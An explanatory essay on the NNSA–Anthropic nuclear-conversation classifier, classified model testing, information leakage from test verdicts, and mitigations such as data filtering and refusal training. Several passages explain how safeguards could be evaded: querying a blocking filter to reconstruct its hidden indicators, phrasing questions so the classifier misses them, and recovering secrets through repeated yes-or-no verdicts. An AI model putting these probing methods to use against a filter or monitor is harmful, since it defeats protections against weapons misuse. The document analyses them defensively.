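A safety team may not need a go-between if the government gives it material that uncleared engineers can build from. NNSA gave Anthropic such material in 2025. On 21 August, Anthropic announced a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

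This is the best-documented case of classified nuclear testing leading to a new protection on a commercial model. Nearly all the detail comes from Anthropic, including the performance figures for its own product. The government's statements are more general. The Department of Energy says on its *AI* page on national security that, through NNSA, it leads the government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk. NNSA has also told Congress that it uses red teaming to reduce the risk of an adversary exploiting AI.

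### From a year of tests to a list

According to Anthropic, work on protections began only after the year of red teaming that started in April 2024. The list, the classifier and the first live use therefore all seem to date from the roughly four months before the announcement.

NNSA gave Anthropic a set of indicators meant to separate potentially concerning conversations about nuclear weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It also supplied some example prompts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't reproduce any of this material. Here are three invented indicators that show what such a list could contain:

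- The user asks for help hiding a purchase from export inspectors.
- The user says the question is for coursework but keeps asking for details that no course would need.
- The user wants a general explanation turned into instructions for making a particular device.

A reader learns nothing about weapons from the indicators, but an engineer could build a filter with them. Anthropic says the red teaming informed the list but doesn't say how. Perhaps the specialists noticed which approaches got useful help out of Claude. Any counter-proliferation expert may also have been able to list some of the indicators before the tests began.

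Governments already publish lists like this for trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has guidelines that name equipment, materials and software with both civil and weapons uses. A company can use them to spot a suspicious order. NNSA has long experience of this kind of work, and the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, a budget request, includes roughly 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications among its priorities.

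It isn't public which part of NNSA wrote the indicators. The most likely author is Nuclear Threat Science, a group the budget request describes as NNSA's lead on how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. That group also deals with radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Anthropic describes the list only in terms of nuclear weapons development, so it isn't clear whether the classifier would flag someone planning a radiological attack.

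### Turning the list into a classifier

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to a spam filter. Engineers usually build such a filter in one of two ways. They can give a language model the list as written instructions and ask it to score a conversation, which makes the filter easy to change because revising an indicator means editing a sentence. Or they can train a model on many labelled examples until it reproduces the labels. The trained filter is often faster and cheaper, but it needs new examples and more training whenever the list changes.

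Anthropic hasn't said which method it used. Axios reports that the company used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier, but Anthropic mentions them only when describing its tests. If Anthropic used the same prompts for both, the test score would overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts.

It's also unclear whether the classifier reads only the user's messages or the model's replies too. Anthropic refers at different points to nuclear queries, exchanges and conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes a tool to detect when AI systems output troubling discussions. A filter that reads only the user's messages can miss a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

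Whatever the method, the team needed labelled examples to test the classifier. NNSA couldn't share its specialists' classified questions, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations. Even with access to all of Claude's traffic, the team might have found few concerning examples, since Anthropic says nuclear conversations are rare.

So Anthropic started from NNSA's prompts and made up hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop), some concerning and some benign. The benign prompts matter as much as the concerning ones because they test whether the filter flags harmless questions. For the invented indicator about export inspectors, a useful test set would include a smuggler asking how to disguise a shipment and a compliance officer asking which permits a shipment needs. A filter that looked for the word "export" would flag both.

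Anthropic then ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked that the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to its comments, and they repeated the cycle. Each side kept something back at every stage:

| What was exchanged | Direction | What probably stayed behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models, for testing | Anthropic to NNSA | Real users' conversations |
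| Indicators and example prompts | NNSA to Anthropic | Classified questions and NNSA's judgments of the answers |
| Synthetic prompts with the classifier's scores | Anthropic to NNSA | Real users' conversations |
| Confirmation of labels, and comments | NNSA to Anthropic | Any reason that was itself classified |

The last column is partly inferred, since Anthropic describes the constraints and doesn't itemize what each side withheld.

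The label check itself leaks a little information. Whenever NNSA confirms that a prompt is concerning, Anthropic learns something about where the government draws the line. Confirming a prompt that openly asks for help building a bomb gives nothing away, but labeling a borderline prompt can. If Anthropic sent two nearly identical engineering questions and NNSA marked one concerning and the other benign, an engineer could compare them and work out which detail worried the specialists.

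NNSA therefore had a reason to prefer obvious examples, and Anthropic says the synthetic data consisted of clear ones. It's not known whether secrecy was the cause, and obvious examples are also easier to invent.

### The reported results

In preliminary testing on synthetic data, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and never labelled a benign prompt as concerning. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios at first reported the errors as benign conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected the story to say that the classifier had passed 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

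Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts of each kind, but the percentages nearly determine the mix. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, and the classifier's only mistakes were missing 5.2% of those, then the overall error rate is 0.052 × *p*. That has to equal 3.8%, so *p* is about 73%. Assuming that FedScoop's count of more than 300 prompts refers to the same test, a set of 315 fits all the figures:

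| | Labelled concerning | Labelled benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerning prompts (230) | 218 | 12 |
| Benign prompts (85) | 0 | 85 |

This is a reconstruction, and slightly different totals would also fit. It still shows that the 96.2% depends on the mix of examples Anthropic chose. A filter that labelled everything as concerning would have been right 73% of the time on this set, but nearly always wrong on Claude's real traffic.

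The dozen or so misses matter more than the overall score, particularly if they all involved one indicator. Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. NNSA saw the results and would have been well placed to judge the misses, since only its staff could compare the missed prompts with the questions that had worried them in the classified tests.

The classifier flagged no benign prompts, which suggests that the team could have caught more harmful ones. Classifiers that produce a score generally have a threshold, and lowering it flags more conversations, both harmful and benign. A high threshold makes sense for a filter that cuts off conversations, because every mistake annoys a user. Here a flag seems to have only triggered a further check, so a false alarm does less harm, although a person or another AI system still looks at an innocent user's conversation.

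### What happened in live use

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic, as what it called an experimental addition to its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) says the tool can block concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. But Anthropic describes monitoring and flagging conversations, and it lists nuclear energy among the harmless subjects.

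Partial coverage weakens a filter quite a lot. Suppose the classifier checks one conversation in ten, chosen at random, and flags 94.8% of the concerning ones it checks. A single concerning conversation would then have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. If the misses are random, someone who had ten of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one flag. But a person who happens to phrase questions in a way the classifier always misses could have a thousand conversations without a flag.

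Real conversations were harder to classify than the test ones. Anthropic says that recent events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons and that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. It doesn't name them, but the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 fit the timing. If Anthropic meant those strikes, the classifier was already running about two months before the announcement.

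These conversations were cleared by a later step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, that reviews several flagged conversations together. For example, a question about how long a country would need to make a bomb is ambiguous on its own. If forty similar questions from the same week all mention the same news story, the news probably prompted it. But grouping could also make someone with worse intentions who asked that week look like another person following the news.

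The false flags contradict Anthropic's statement elsewhere in the announcement that the test results suggest the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Conversations about current events are arguably a different category, but they are just as legitimate, and the test did not reveal the problem. This is fairly ordinary for a filter tested on clear examples, but it is a reason not to read "zero false positives" as a description of how the classifier performs with real users.

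Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches the right things in live use comes from its own red teamers. Some were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was active, and it flagged the prompts. In one respect this was a better test than the synthetic one, because the red teamers weren't writing examples for this classifier. But they were trying to make their prompts look concerning, while someone who really wanted weapons help would have every reason to make theirs look harmless.

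The announcement contains no case of a real user caught seeking weapons information and no count of how many live flags were correct. Misses are even harder to count because NNSA's experts can't review the conversations that the classifier passed as benign. There appears to be no public account of how the classifier has performed since 2025.

### What the list keeps from a finding, and what it loses

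The indicators describe what the specialists consider a worrying conversation. Anthropic's staff could have guessed some of them, but they would probably have flagged physics students and missed things that only a weapons specialist would notice. With the list, they can build a filter without learning any facts about weapons. Other developers could do the same, and Anthropic planned to share its approach with them through the Frontier Model Forum.

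The list doesn't include the model's answer or the judgment that the answer was right, so a classifier built from it can't detect whether Claude gave a correct figure, made one up or refused. It could flag a conversation in which the model behaved perfectly, and it should if the user was seeking a weapon.

The classifier also leaves the original fault in place. If NNSA had found that Claude answered a certain question too well, Claude would still answer it, and the classifier would at best flag the question. To remove the fault, the safety team would have to retrain the model or block the answer.

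The most serious limit is that the more secret the reason for a concern, the less likely NNSA is to be able to put it on the list. Suppose a specialist asks Claude a question that looks to an outsider like ordinary engineering homework, but the answer solves a problem that has held up weapons programmes for years. An indicator that caught this conversation would have to name the subject, and anyone who read the indicator would learn that the subject matters to weapons programmes.

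This probably makes the filter better at catching amateurs than professionals. An amateur is likely to mention bombs, or to ask for things in an order that gives the purpose away. A scientist in a state weapons programme can ask one narrow question at a time and never mention a weapon.

NNSA could cover some of the secret subjects by writing broader indicators, such as one for a whole branch of engineering. But a broad indicator would flag many students and working engineers, and the review step would have to clear them without information on which narrow subject had caused the concern. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar difficulty in its research on threats to civilian nuclear sites, linking the sensitivity of nuclear information to uncertainty about which AI safeguards to develop and deploy.

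### Objections to the project

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is sceptical of AI companies' growing involvement in nuclear matters. She and Sofia Guerra make the case in detail in the institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which is mainly about using AI to produce licensing documents for nuclear plants. Several of its arguments are also relevant to the classifier.

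They argue that guardrails on these models can always be bypassed, citing research on attacks that work across many models. That is a strong claim, but developers have struggled to disprove it. Adding a separate classifier means an attacker has to get past both Claude's own refusals and the filter that monitors the conversation, but a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other.

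A filter can expose its indicators if attackers can tell when it flags a message. If it blocks messages, a patient user can send hundreds of variations, see which ones get through and gradually work out the indicators, perhaps recovering much of a list that NNSA never meant to publish. A filter that only alerts Anthropic's staff reveals much less, although a suspended account is also a clue. Monitoring therefore protects the list better than blocking does, but Claude may already have answered by the time anyone reviews the alert.

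Khlaaf and Guerra also object to giving AI companies access to nuclear secrets that they lack the expertise to recognize or manage. They cite OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories, saying it would require sensitive information to reach OpenAI through training or as inputs. It may not, since the announced plan was to run the model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which can be done without sending anything back to OpenAI.

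The classifier is an even weaker example of the problem they describe, because NNSA wrote the list so that Anthropic wouldn't need secrets. Their point about expertise still applies in a small way. When uncleared staff use an AI model to generate hundreds of variations on NNSA's prompts, one of them might include classified information, and probably nobody at the company would notice. NNSA's staff might notice when the prompts came back to them, but they would then have to work out how to object without confirming anything classified.

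Khlaaf and Guerra warn that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data will contain that knowledge, and that users may be able to extract it. On this view, the most important safeguard is to keep such data from AI companies. A sceptic might add that a model trained on public text contains no secrets, so a filter for nuclear conversations guards against very little.

Anthropic justifies the work largely as prevention, saying that as models become more capable, someone needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. The Department of Energy makes a related argument in its budget request, asking for money to study, among other things, how AI tools combined with open-source computer codes could help an adversary. This concern applies even if a model was never trained on secret material.

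According to *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and the government classified his work. Nobody built the weapon, so the episode doesn't prove that the design would have worked. Phillips had to find and understand the material himself. A model that can do part of that for someone less able may be dangerous even when every fact it uses is public. A filter that looks at what the user is trying to do could still catch the attempt.

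## Government-run tests and tools that give a verdict without the reasons

NNSA can still check subjects that are too sensitive to put on a shareable list. Its specialists can keep what they know inside a secure system and send the developer only a result, such as "pass" or "concerning". The government could do this in three ways:

- It could copy the developer's model into a classified environment and test it there.
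- It could train a filter on classified examples and give the developer the finished filter.
- It could keep that filter on its own computers and label any text the developer sends.

NNSA has tested copies of Claude in a classified environment since 2024. There appears to be no public evidence that NNSA has given any developer a finished nuclear filter or runs a checker that developers can query.

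Anthropic's classifier is the closest public example of a shared filter, though Anthropic built it, using indicators and example prompts from NNSA, which also checked the labels. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. The nearest example of a hosted checker is Mjölnir, a testbed from the Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, users upload a model and attack it to see how easily it can be manipulated or made to leak information. The testbed serves utilities and grid operators, and nothing in the article suggests that it tests nuclear knowledge.

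### Testing a copy of the model

The main public account of where NNSA tested Claude is a brief one from Axios. It reports that the work took place in a top secret environment, that the pilot ran through February 2025, and that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare Claude for government use. The government wanted to use the model as well as test it. A later Axios story describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings.

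AWS runs a Top Secret cloud for government customers generally. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced that customers could use an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet there through Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. NNSA may have used Bedrock for its later tests. Its first tests used Claude 3 Sonnet, which wasn't one of the two models available at the launch, so they were probably run another way.

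AWS says Bedrock doesn't retain customers' queries or share them with the companies that made the models. If NNSA tested Claude on those terms, Anthropic, which made Claude, would have seen neither the questions nor the answers.

Copying a commercial model into NNSA's systems is easy because its weights aren't normally classified. Asking the model questions doesn't change its weights, so the secrets would be in NNSA's records of the test. If NNSA trained the copy further on classified documents, the copy itself could become classified.

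The copy may also behave differently from the public product. Claude's nuclear classifier runs alongside the model on Anthropic's service, but nothing public indicates that it ran beside the copy NNSA tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests commercial models, says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If such a model fails, it can give dangerous help, though the public version might still refuse. At a minimum, the developer needs an unclassified statement of which version NNSA tested.

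More companies now have agreements that allow this kind of testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but the announcement doesn't specify how many were classified or concerned nuclear weapons. Some may have concerned nuclear weapons, because CAISI also leads a government taskforce on AI and national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department and ten national laboratories among the taskforce's founding members, and radiological and nuclear security among its subjects.

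NNSA could also test models in a new cloud for Secret Restricted Data, which it built with AWS and announced at the end of June (NNSA, 2026). It is the first cloud authorized to process such data across NNSA's whole enterprise. That could be important for testing, because a specialist's question may contain Restricted Data, and a system approved for Top Secret material presumably isn't automatically approved for Restricted Data.

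But the announcement doesn't mention testing AI companies' models. It lists engineering, simulation, data analysis and the Genesis Mission, a government programme to apply AI to science. An earlier AWS contract also suggests a purpose other than testing. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA explores pilot project with AWS for Genesis, fed spending site says* (2026) put the contract's value at up to $30.7 million and said the money came from NNSA's Weapons Activities office.

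Speed is another reason to want a cloud. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, directed NNSA to seek, within 120 days, the ability to do "rapid systematic testing" of models for nuclear and radiological risks. How far NNSA got isn't public. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reported that the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, has since said it can't keep up with industry on a procurement cycle of five to seven years. He was talking about the agency's own use of AI, but a test environment that took that long to buy would arrive too late to test models that developers replace every few months.

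### Why a finished filter might be classified

A filter trained on classified examples might well be classified too, since the file could either contain classified information or reveal it.

A filter trained on classified examples could contain classified information, because neural networks sometimes memorize parts of their training data. A filter that only outputs "concerning" or "benign" can't reproduce a document, but an engineer who has the filter's file can search for the messages that get the highest scores, and some of those might closely resemble the classified examples.

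Even a filter that had memorized nothing could reveal a secret through its labels. For example, NNSA might train a filter to flag questions about [component] only when the user mentions a quantity in the range that matters for a weapon. An engineer could send the same question with different quantities, note where the label changes, and so find the edge of the range without reading a classified document.

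The government couldn't stop this once the developer had the file, because the engineer could run a million messages through it overnight. NNSA could avoid the problem by training only on unclassified examples, but the result would have much the same gaps as a filter built from a shareable list.

With a hosted checker, the classified file stays on government computers. NNSA can count the queries, refuse suspicious ones and update the filter without sending anyone a new copy. But every label would travel from a classified system to an unclassified network. Nobody could review them by hand at the speed of live traffic, so an official would have to approve the automatic release of labels in advance.

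To check live traffic, the developer would also have to send its users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency, and Anthropic wouldn't share those with NNSA even while building its classifier. If the developer sent only invented prompts, as Anthropic did, the checker would just help engineers test their own filter.

### How much a verdict gives away

Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. An answer that halves the number of equally likely possibilities carries 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no answer can carry. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most 10 bits, enough to single out one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely values.

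An engineer who could ask any yes-or-no question would first ask whether the secret value was among the first 512 on a list of 1,024. Each answer would halve the remaining values, and the tenth would leave only one.

A real filter may be less convenient. If it flags a message only when the message contains the correct value, an engineer who tries one value at a time will nearly always get "benign". The first answer gives only about 0.011 bits of information, and finding the value takes about 500 tries on average. But if the filter accepts long messages, the engineer can put 512 values in one message and again halve the list with each answer.

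The list of possible answers is often short. If a model gives three different answers to the same question, for example, two yes-or-no verdicts are enough to identify the correct one. Revealing only a few bits is therefore not necessarily safe. One bit confirming that a model's complete, detailed answer is right could do more harm than fifty bits about which subjects are on a test.

A score on 200 questions has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200 failures, so it carries at most log₂(201), or about 7.7 bits, and only if all the scores are equally likely. An engineer who already knows that the model fails about 4% of the time expects around 8 failures, and the exact score adds only about 3.5 bits.

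More detailed results can carry far more. Here are the maximums for a 200-question test divided in various ways:

| What NNSA returns | Most it can carry |
| --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Number of failures | 7.7 bits |
| Failures in each of 4 categories of 50 questions | 22.7 bits |
| Failures in each of 20 topics of 10 questions | 69.2 bits |
| Result for every question | 200 bits |

These figures are for one test, and a developer may take many. An engineer could submit two versions of a model that differ in a single answer. If NNSA counts only answers that are both dangerous and correct, and the number of failures rises from 8 to 9, the new answer is correct. (This assumes that the question is on the test and that the model always answers it the same way.)

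Honest engineers also commonly look for faults by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the test, so NNSA couldn't easily tell debugging from spying by looking at the submissions.

### Limiting what leaks

NNSA could limit the number of tests. Five pass-or-fail results per model would reveal at most 5 bits of information. But engineers can run their own automated tests hundreds of times a day, and with only five official tests they could submit only changes they were already fairly sure of. They would need to find most of their mistakes some other way. The limit would also have to account for companies that take the same test and compare results.

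Time may limit the number of test rounds anyway. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes an executive order that lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. If each round of testing and repair took a week, there would be time for about four.

Another defence is to keep the test set fixed. NNSA and a developer could agree on 300 prompts for a hosted checker, and a classification reviewer could look at all 300 labels together before releasing any. If the filter stayed the same, the developer would get at most 300 bits from it, however often it ran the prompts. The drawback is that the developer's engineers could not check new prompts, such as a strange phrasing from yesterday's traffic.

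Using fixed questions to test a whole model makes it easier to compare two versions, which helps a spy as much as an engineer. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until its score improves may also end up with one that is safe only on those 200 questions.

NNSA could also give coarse answers. With a 5% limit on a 200-question test, a model passes with 10 or fewer failures. An engineer who cuts failures from 40 to 11 gets "fail" both times and might abandon a nearly finished repair. Three bands, such as "pass", "close" and "far off", would prevent that mistake, and each answer would carry at most 1.6 bits of information.

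Even a pass-or-fail verdict can reveal the result of a single question if a model has exactly 10 failures, the most allowed for a pass, because one more turns the pass into a fail. Finding a model at that threshold would take several tests, so coarse verdicts work best together with a limit on the number of tests.

All of these measures make a verdict harder to dispute. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, and Anthropic objected that the potential security issue behind the order didn't justify it, according to AP. The company could make that argument because it knew something about the government's concern. A developer told only "fail" can ask NNSA to recheck the result but can't point to a mistake in it.

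### Information barriers and zero-knowledge inspections

Arms-control researchers have a similar problem. Past treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers, but a future one might require countries to dismantle warheads. An inspector would then have to confirm that a warhead was real without learning its design. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) ask whether someone can prove that "this object is a nuclear weapon" without revealing anything else.

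The traditional solution is an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures between the measurement and the inspector. A detector measures the object's radiation, electronics compare the measurement with what a warhead should produce, and the inspector sees only the outcome, for instance as a green or red light. NNSA's classified testing works in a similar way, but with people in place of the equipment. The specialists see the questions and answers and share only the result.

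An inspector might extract the data that a barrier hides, or the weapon's owner might tamper with the barrier so that a dummy passes, as Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify.

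*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, proposes an inspection in which nobody measures the secret. Suppose Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to convince Bob that the numbers match without revealing them. She secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. If each cup had held 12 marbles, Alice would have put 88 in each bucket, and Bob would still have counted 100.

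If the cups held different numbers, Alice could hide this only by guessing Bob's choice in advance. Her chance of succeeding would be 1 in 2 for one round and 1 in 32 for five. For warheads, detectors replace the buckets. In a presentation at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston (2015) described a country secretly preloading the detectors with the "negative" of a reference warhead's image. The inspector then chooses at random which detectors to use on the reference and which on the object being tested. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

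The technique is still experimental. Sandia National Laboratories examined the proposal in a tabletop exercise in September 2014, which Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues described in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015). *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of it experimentally. Some later designs allow a small information leak. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), inspectors can work out at most the combined properties of the object and a filter placed with it, and a thicker filter makes that information less useful. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues returned to an information barrier in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026). Their proof of concept uses simple analog components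 to count signals only within chosen energy ranges.

The comparison between warhead inspection and AI testing holds when the only decision is whether to release a model. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) says an ideal inspection should pass every real warhead and, if the owner is honest, reveal only whether the object is genuine. Likewise, a good test of an AI model for nuclear risks would pass every safe model and reveal only that it had passed.

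But there is no reference model that everyone agrees is safe, and even if there were, a developer wouldn't want to prove that its new model was identical to it. Repeating a test on the same warhead five times also only makes the inspector surer of one fact, whereas testing five repaired models gives an engineer five facts to compare.

AI tests also differ from warhead verification in who holds the secret. A country proves something about its own warhead, whereas NNSA uses secret questions to test somebody else's model. Bob's random choice stops Alice from cheating, but it doesn't help a developer who suspects that NNSA marked its model unfairly. NNSA could publish a digital fingerprint of its encrypted question list before the test, and a cleared auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the questions.

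Warhead inspections and model tests differ most in what happens after a failure. If one of Alice's cups holds 28 marbles instead of 30, a bucket comes to 98 instead of 100, and Bob learns the size of the difference. The method keeps the secret only when everything matches. That is acceptable in an inspection because a country that submits a dummy has broken the rules, and the inspector doesn't have to fix the dummy. A developer whose model fails has to repair it, and its engineers would want details of the failure, like Bob's 98. For a nuclear finding, those details are what NNSA is least able to show them.

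## Choosing a fix when the fault is not described

A safety team that receives only a verdict still has to change something. As with any dangerous subject, it can remove material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, review accounts, or restrict who can use the model. These options require very different amounts of information about the finding.

| Fix | What the team must know | What else it affects |
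| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove training data | The subject, before training starts | Anything harmless the model would have learned from the same text |
| Train refusals | The subject, and roughly how people ask about it | Harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Signs of a dangerous conversation | Harmless conversations with the same signs |
| Review accounts | How someone seeking a weapon behaves over time | The privacy of everyone whose records the company keeps |
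| Restrict access | Only that the fault is serious | Every excluded user, on every subject |

These entries are judgments about how the fixes would apply to a nuclear finding. The published experiments mostly concern biology and medicine.

### Removing material from the training data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. If the developer leaves a subject out of that text, the model should know less about it. The developer wouldn't need to know which answer worried NNSA, and could gather examples of weapons text from public sources.

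In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code didn't drop significantly. When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

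This is weak evidence about nuclear weapons. The filter covered them, but the questions came from WMDP, a public test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge, so the result may not hold for a model capable enough to worry NNSA.

The experiment also shows a danger of testing a fix on invented examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on synthetic documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model with no filtering. They suspect this happened because the real documents differed from the synthetic ones. A team working from a sanitized summary would have to rely on invented examples too.

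Other experiments found larger effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had an AI model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of two question formats, and they showed no measurable loss in unrelated skills. The researchers then tried to teach the knowledge back with 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models with protections added after training.

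Developers can also filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) marked tokens for the model to ignore, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Their largest model was as weak on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology.

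This suggests that a developer could remove weapons design and keep reactor physics if someone could label the border between them. An uncleared engineer could label only the obvious parts.

All of this comes too late for the model NNSA tested, because the developer would have to train a new one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a possible way around the delay. During training, the developer steers knowledge of one field into a set of parameters (the model's internal numbers) that it can later erase. A developer that had done this for nuclear engineering could, in principle, erase those parameters when a finding arrived, even if it knew only that the finding concerned nuclear engineering. The model would also lose any legitimate nuclear knowledge stored there.

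Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. But Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo this. Their method makes knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does, but they apply it during pretraining, so it wouldn't help a finished model.

Another possible fix, teaching the model false answers, can backfire. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed misleading biology documents into the training data, the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions often rose. Uncleared nuclear engineers also couldn't be sure that an invented answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

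Successfully filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using what it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models performed well. A model with web search could find such passages itself. The researchers note that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits the extra danger. But a model that combines many obscure passages might still save that person a lot of work.

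It's hard to tell how much of this companies already do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weights model mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, called the companies "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining. Anthropic says it filtered the training data for Claude Opus 4.6, but its description of the filtering doesn't mention weapons.

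### Refusals and filters

Refusal training can be done on a finished model. The team writes prompts that the model should decline and similar harmless ones that it should answer, then trains the model on both. They need to know the subject and have some idea of how people would ask about it.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusal training works against openly malicious prompts but can fail when users hide their purpose, because the model is judging the intent behind the question. In the paper's example, OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 answered an ambiguous question with actionable details. OpenAI's alternative trains the model to judge whether its own answer is safe, so that it can explain a subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI reports that this improved safety on dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful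 uses.

For a nuclear finding, someone would still have to decide which details are dangerous. Uncleared engineers could select them by type, for example by training the model to give no quantities in any answer about weapon design. That rule would cover a secret number without anyone disclosing it. It wouldn't help when the dangerous answer is about something outsiders wouldn't recognize as weapon design.

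A separate filter is quicker to change than the model. Like the classifier Anthropic built from NNSA's indicators, it can work from signs in the conversation, and engineers can make it stricter without knowing exactly where the danger begins. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes doing this for cybersecurity. The company set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. With the margin in place, someone who finds a small gap in the filter will usually get only harmless requests through. The margin for Claude Fable 5 was larger than at any previous launch, and Anthropic says many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

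### Accounts and access

Account reviewers look at what a user has done over days or weeks, and can close an account. They need to know how people seeking weapons behave, but they don't need any information about the model's fault. Anthropic requires that customers' data from Fable 5 be kept for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get past the safeguards. The company says this causes real problems with customers. It hasn't published how much misuse the policy prevents.

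Restricting access takes even less knowledge of the fault. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Developers may eventually be able to vary a model's knowledge in a similar way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions an alternative to data filtering that can produce two models, one with a dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it. A model with nuclear knowledge might serve reactor engineers whose employers vouch for them. Developers would need to check identities, and a physics student with no employer would probably get the weaker model.

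### A blind patch on 20 topics

In the invented test, all eight failures fall in one of 20 topics. Suppose each topic also gets 1,000 harmless conversations a day. The team knows that one topic is faulty but not which one.

| What the team blocks | Harmless conversations stopped per day | Chance of closing the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 topics | 20,000 | 100% |
| 5 topics chosen at random | 5,000 | 25% |
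| The 5 topics in a category that NNSA names | 5,000 | 100% |
| The 1 topic that NNSA names | 1,000 | 100% |

Blocking more topics at random never improves the trade-off, because each extra topic stops another 1,000 harmless conversations and adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Blocking five random topics cuts the expected number of failures from eight to six, but this average is misleading because any actual model would have either none or all eight.

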